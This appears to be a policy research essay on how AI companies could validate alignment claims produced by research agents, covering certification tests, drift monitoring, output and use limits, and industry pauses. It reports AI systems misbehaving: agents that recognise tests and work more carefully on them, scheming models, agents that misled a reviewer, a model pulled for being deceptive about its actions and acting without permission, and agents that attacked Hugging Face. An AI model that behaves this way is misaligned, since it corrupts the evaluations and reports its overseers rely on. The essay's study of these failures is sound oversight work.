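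The tasks should include sound results, planted flaws and true negative results. In the invented sycophancy example, the company might give the agent a method that works and see whether it measures the improvement correctly. The company might then copy some test conversations into the training data and see whether the agent notices. For a true negative result, it would supply a method that many runs have shown to be useless. An agent that keeps rerunning the method until it gets a good score will fail this task. If each run has a 5% chance of a misleadingly good score, ten runs have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

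Suppose the company will accept an error rate of up to 2%. By the rule of three, 150 tasks without an error would be enough, but an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail that test more than half the time. A test of 390 tasks that allows three errors gives the same protection, and that agent would pass it 87% of the time.

Even so, a 2% error rate on the test doesn't mean that 2% of the agent's later claims will be false. Suppose the agent reports an effect for 2% of useless methods and 80% of useful ones. If half of the methods it tries are useful, about 2% of its positive claims are false. If only a tenth are useful, about 18% are false. The company should certify the two rates separately and use audits to estimate what share of the agent's methods are useful.

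The certificate might cover only claims that a training method changes a benchmark score in models with up to 7 billion parameters. It would not cover why the method works or whether it would work in a production model. Each claim would also need a record showing that the agent had followed the certified process. If the agent changed its code after approval, the company should reject the claim even if a rerun gives the same number, just as a load that missed a sterilization limit is rejected even if it passes a sterility test. The agent could still repeat the work under the certified process.

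To monitor for drift, the company might mix 20 tasks with known answers into the agent's work each day and raise an alarm if the agent gets four or more wrong in five days. In any five days, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% if the error rate is still 1%, and the chance of an alarm is 74% if the rate has risen to 5%. After an alarm, the company would suspend the certificate and recheck everything since the last good result, as laboratories and aseptic factories do. Agents reach 80 claims a day by the end of the worked example, so five days of work is 400 claims.

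### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate applies to one version of a process, and AI companies replace their models quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that leading models have held the top spot on Epoch AI's capability index for a median of about seven weeks. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024.

This is only a rough guide to how long a company would use one research agent, because the lead often passes to a competitor. But release dates listed by Epoch AI suggest similar intervals within one company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 ten weeks after that, and Opus 4.8 after another six.

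If a company uses a model for seven weeks and certification takes three, the certificate covers the last four. If certification takes six weeks, the certificate covers only one, and if it takes eight, the company has stopped using the model before the certificate is issued. The clinical laboratory schedule of three test rounds a year would be far too slow, because a model used for seven weeks would have about a 60% chance of never being tested.

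Certification can be fast for crisp tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents took about 1.6 agent-hours per method, so 390 similar tasks would take about 620 agent-hours and cost about $2,500 in model use. Fifty agents could finish in 13 hours. People would need much longer to write the tasks and establish the answers, but they could do this before the new model was available.

Open-ended research is much slower to certify. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days per question. If a test had 390 such questions and an expert needed three days to grade each answer, grading would take 1,170 working days. Finishing in four weeks would take almost 60 experts, and only about two of the seven weeks would be left for certified work.

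The company could keep using the old, certified agent while it tested the new one. After a small change, it could repeat only part of the test. The FDA similarly bases the amount of new work on how a change might affect the product. A new model would still need the full test, because it could change any part of the agent's behaviour.

During a fast takeoff, a better model might arrive every two weeks. Even a one-week certification would then take up half the time before each model was replaced, so a company that insisted on certificates would do much of its research with an older model. It would be tempted to use the new model before certification was complete. The FDA expects manufacturers to sell drugs before completing qualification only in rare cases, such as a shortage of a necessary medicine. A company in a race could easily make that exception its normal practice.

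### Would the results carry over to fuzzy tasks?

Tasks with known answers are mostly crisp, but many of the claims a company most needs to trust are fuzzy. The little evidence available supports this objection. Agents built on the same model did well on Chen and colleagues' scored problems but poorly on Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended ones.

Clinical laboratories haven't solved this problem either. When they disagree too much about a sample, the programme doesn't grade it and gives them all an artificial score of 100%. CMS warns that this score doesn't reflect performance and requires laboratories to verify their accuracy in another way. If an AI company treated ungraded fuzzy tasks as passes, its certificate would appear to cover much more than it did.

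Carlsmith suggests measuring how well a skill carries over to harder tasks. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about how it would do on level 3. For research agents, the middle level could be questions that experts once disputed and later evidence settled, though the company would need unpublished cases.

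This would show whether reliability falls as tasks become fuzzier, but the results would be hard to extrapolate. If an agent made errors on 1% of crisp tasks and 5% of the middle group, its error rate on truly fuzzy tasks might be 10% or 50%. Sterilisation engineers can extrapolate because they know how the number of spores falls with time, but researchers have no comparable rule for how error rates change with fuzziness.

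Carlsmith narrows the problem by asking only for agents that match the best human researchers, since superhuman research would be much harder to evaluate. Tools that reveal what a model is trying to do could also supply evidence on tasks that nobody can grade. They might show that an agent was doing its best, though its best judgement could still be wrong. Until researchers have directly measured whether performance on the test carries over to other kinds of claims, a certificate should cover only claims like those in the test. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly so that benchmarks fixed in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, would decide whether a method worked.

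### Would an agent work the same way outside the test?

Laboratory staff, unlike spores, can recognise a test, so a laboratory could pass by taking more care with test samples than with patients' specimens. CMS therefore requires laboratories to treat both the same way, with the same staff, equipment and number of repeats. It also forbids them to send test samples to another laboratory, even if they would normally send a patient's specimen there.

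An agent might also work more carefully on tasks that look like tests. Developers train agents on graded tasks, which may teach them to do this without any plan to deceive. Carlsmith is more concerned about scheming models, which could deliberately mislead researchers about how they will behave on other tasks. More test questions wouldn't help if the model recognised them all as tests.

The company can make test tasks harder to recognize by taking them from the agents' ordinary work. It might save some real questions, establish the answers by repeated experiments, and give the questions to later agents in the usual format. It can also compare the error rate on the test with the rate found in a random audit of ordinary claims. Suppose an agent makes 4 errors in 400 test tasks, but auditors find 15 in 300 ordinary claims. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The agent may have recognized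 the test, or the ordinary tasks may have been harder. Either way, the company should suspend the certificate, because the test has underestimated the error rate.

Published evidence on this objection is indirect. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents misled their reviewer, but this happened during ordinary scored work, and the researchers did not measure whether noticing a test made an agent's research more reliable. A company could measure this by giving agents the same tasks twice, once labelled as a test and once as ordinary work. A difference in error rates would show that the labels mattered, but if the rates were the same, the agents might have recognised the test both times.

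## Limiting output to what can be validated

A company that has more claims than it can validate, even with audits and certificates, can limit how many it produces or how it uses them. Suppose its agents make 40 claims a week and it can replicate five. Under an output limit, it tells the agents to make only five. The agents can keep making 40 under a use limit, but nobody may rely on a claim until it has passed replication. The company can also delay training stronger models, so that validation has more time before a release depends on it.

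Slowing capability development doesn't necessarily limit research output. A company could stop training new models while its existing ones kept producing alignment claims faster than anyone could check them.

### Dividing a fixed computing budget

An output limit need not leave computers idle, because the company can move computing power from production to validation. Suppose it has C units of computing power a day. A claim takes p units to produce and v units to validate, and production gets a share x of the total. No backlog forms if the company validates as many claims as it produces:

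xC/p = (1 − x)C/v

Solving for x gives production's share:

x = p/(p + v)

If every claim must be validated, and validating a claim takes four times the resources of producing it, production gets 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the total resources. If only a tenth of the claims need validation, validation takes an average of 0.4 times the resources of production per claim, and production's share rises to 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 71%.

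With 100 units of computing power a day, different costs would have these effects:

| Cost of producing a claim | Cost of validating it | Claims that need validation | Production's share | Claims a day | Validated a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | All | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | A tenth | 71% | 71 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | All | 11% | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 2 | All | 33% | 33 | 33 |

When validation takes more resources than production, making validation more efficient increases validated output much more than making agents more productive. Halving the resources needed for production raises validated output by 11%, while halving those needed for validation raises it by 67%.

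Production should get a slightly smaller share than the formula gives, because the wait for validation becomes very long when validators have no spare capacity. Keeping validation at 90% of its capacity would lower production's share from 20% to about 18%.

The formula also works for money. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks of the Purdue project would have cost about $15,000, and a full review would cost about $190,000. To avoid a backlog, a combined budget could therefore put only about 7% into production. Chen and colleagues' methods are much cheaper to check. Rerunning each one three times would take about three times as much computing power as the original, so production could have a quarter of the budget.

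But a company can't always turn computing power into validation. Suppose each of the 20 claims in the table's first row also needs three hours of an expert's attention, and the company's experts have a total of 24 hours a day available. They can validate only eight claims a day, which takes 40 of the 100 units. The company could use the other 60 to check the same eight claims more thoroughly. If it used them for capability research instead, the output limit would help capabilities pull further ahead.

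### Caps on submissions and coordinated releases

Some scientific venues have limited submissions. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, allowed each author at most 25 submissions in 2025. That October, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting surveys and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them.

Such rules limit submissions to one venue but don't limit how much agents produce. Two authors submitting up to 25 papers each as sole authors could still submit all 45 of the potential papers from Purdue. A company could get around a per-agent cap even more easily by starting more agents, so the limit would have to apply to the agents' total output.

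A low cap could still improve the quality of the claims that are submitted. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that publishing depends on authors checking their own work before reviewers do. When authors produce more papers than they can read, some reach reviewers without that first check. An author who may submit only three papers has a good reason to read 45 drafts carefully enough to pick the best three, or at least to have a trusted colleague do it.

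Mathematicians have asked AI companies for restraint, but not for a numerical limit. On 11 September 2026, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that companies were harming the field by using its problems as a benchmark. Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that the companies' restraint would be enough, because anyone with access to the models can run them on famous problems.

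OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group advises OpenAI on the standards of mathematical research and on how to assess and communicate results, and it helps coordinate the release of the company's results. Coordination can spread the reviewing among suitable people and give earlier researchers proper credit, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of reviewing. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. One reviewer would need more than eight years to check them at three working days each, although many came with Lean proofs and should take less time.

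### Pauses and pledges that concern capability

AI companies have done much more to slow capability development, at least for short periods. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then prioritized moving safety and alignment work to more secure systems so that this work could resume first.

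That priority matters because a general pause also stops validation. In September, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. During such a pause, researchers can't replicate claims about those models or test methods on them, even if agents keep producing claims about smaller ones.

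OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company's head of safety systems gave these reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base.

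On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines under which a company would have to present a safety case before frontier reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

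The guidelines do not cover deployment, and OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star", The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, the company had begun to use safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the stages as research, internal use and public release.

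Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its limits on AI development. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported at the time. In November, it postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Smaller-scale research continued, and dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety, security and compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

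#### Proposals for pacing the whole industry

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

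In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide coordination.

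In a New York State Assembly (2026) statement, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also call on companies to pace development together while alignment catches up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a complete halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. However, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

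All of these company measures and proposals concern capability development or the release of models. None limits how many alignment claims agents may produce.

### What a slowdown does to the backlog

Slowing capabilities progress can reduce the backlog indirectly, because the agents that produce alignment claims run on the same models. In the worked example, a slowdown that lengthened the doubling time of output from four months to eight would cut the backlog after a year from about 7,000 claims to 1,200. Validation would probably slow too, since it also relies on AI. If it doubled every 24 months instead of 12, the backlog would be about 2,100, still less than a third of the original figure.

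A single delay does much less, and its benefit depends on what the agents do during it. Suppose the laboratory pauses capability work for six weeks at the end of the year, when agents are producing 80 claims a day and the laboratory can validate 20. If the agents carry on as before, the backlog grows by about 2,500 claims. Suppose the laboratory instead moves all of the agents' computing power to validation. If validating a claim takes four times as much computing power as producing one, the laboratory can validate 40 a day and reduce the backlog by about 1,700.

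Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. The company can use the model for alignment research and validation during that time, which gives safety research a head start. Two weeks is long enough to rerun thousands of small experiments, but too short for a certification that takes three weeks or a replication that takes eight.

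Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. If reaching a dangerous level of capability takes six more generations of models, as he optimistically assumes, six waits would add at most 84 days. That is less than a quarter of a year, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Anthropic presents the wait as a small experimental first step, and Amodei says it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

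OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would link the two rates more directly. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold, however long that took. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the models.

### Would an output limit lose the race?

The main objection to an output limit is that it slows alignment research while capability research continues. If alignment methods arrive too late, it may not matter that researchers have validated every one of them.

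This objection is strong if the company cuts production and moves the freed resources to capability research, but weaker if it moves them to validation. In the computing example, a company that puts all its computing into production makes 100 claims a day and validates none. With the no-backlog division, it makes 20 and validates all of them, so it has fewer ideas but more results on which it can base a decision.

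Unvalidated ideas also have value as leads. Under a strict limit, Chen and colleagues might have missed the best of their 1,601 methods. The benefit of producing more leads depends on how well a company can choose among them.

Suppose that one idea in 50 is good and that validation always recognises it. Over 100 days, a company that produces and validates 20 ideas a day finds 40 good ones. A company that produces 71 a day has 142 good ideas among 7,100. If it validates a tenth of the 7,100, chosen at random, it finds about 14 good ones. If it instead chose that tenth from ideas recommended by a forecaster who correctly judged 70% of the good ideas and 70% of the bad ones, it would find about 32. At 80% accuracy, it would find about 54.

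Producing more leads would therefore help only with the better forecaster, even if forecasts required no resources. The best general models predict the direction of small machine-learning experiments about as accurately as that forecaster, so one good enough for crisp tasks may already exist. Nobody has shown comparable accuracy on fuzzy tasks, so a company might do better there to produce fewer ideas and examine each one properly.

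Any limit should exempt reports of problems. If an agent could submit only five claims a week, it would have to choose between announcing a new training method and reporting that a monitor had missed some deception. An agent rewarded for useful methods might well leave out the report.

### Limiting use under commercial pressure

A use limit seems to avoid this dilemma because it doesn't restrict how many ideas agents can explore. A company could enforce it on its own agents as it would an embargo on unreplicated claims.

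Safety cases could apply the same rule to people's decisions. A run could go ahead only if the claims in its safety case had passed their checks, and the company could leave thousands of other claims unvalidated. But requiring a safety case doesn't guarantee that its claims have been checked, because a persuasive argument can rest on an untested claim. The managers with a veto would have to ask how each important claim had been validated and refuse the run if the answer was unsatisfactory.

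OpenAI's guidelines also recommend tracking every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Without such records, the company might reject a claim that the model was safe but keep using data the model had produced.

The difficulty comes when waiting is expensive. In an invented example, a check would delay a release by a week and cost the company $50 million in lost sales. There is a 5% chance that the check would reveal a flaw, which would otherwise cost the company $500 million and other people $2 billion. The company's expected saving is:

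0.05 × $500 million = $25 million

It would therefore lose money by waiting. Counting the harm to everyone, the check is worth $125 million and should clearly go ahead.

Competition makes this problem worse, because much of the $50 million may be sales lost to a competitor. If every company had to make the same check, the delay might cost each of them only $10 million, and waiting would be in their own interest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar position, in which each company has a reason to press on whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer to slow down together. The open letter's signatories, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also acknowledge that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone.

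OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes voluntarily make a sacrifice. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model would not have been good for users, but a product that deceives its customers is also bad for business. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a profitable model with a flaw that customers haven't noticed.

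Insiders give reasons to expect some companies to fail that test. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned in protest at what he considered a lack of care across the industry. thezvi quotes him alongside the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Brundage criticises companies for releasing products with known flaws, which speeds up shipping but teaches them nothing new. If he is right, more validation would not be enough by itself, because some companies would release a model even after it failed a check.

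Outside supervision could help, but a use limit is hard to supervise because an evaluator would have to find out what a decision really relied on. Managers might cite a validated claim as the reason for a release they had already decided on. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be more likely to notice this than people who see only a published report. However, thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

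The division of computing power is easier to check. An evaluator with access to the usage logs could see whether 80% of an alignment team's budget went to validation without reading any of the team's claims. The company might label other work as validation, so the evaluator would still need to inspect a random sample of the jobs. OpenAI's monitoring is a small precedent for reserving computing power this way. It adds an estimated 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, so monitoring accounts for about a sixth of the combined total.
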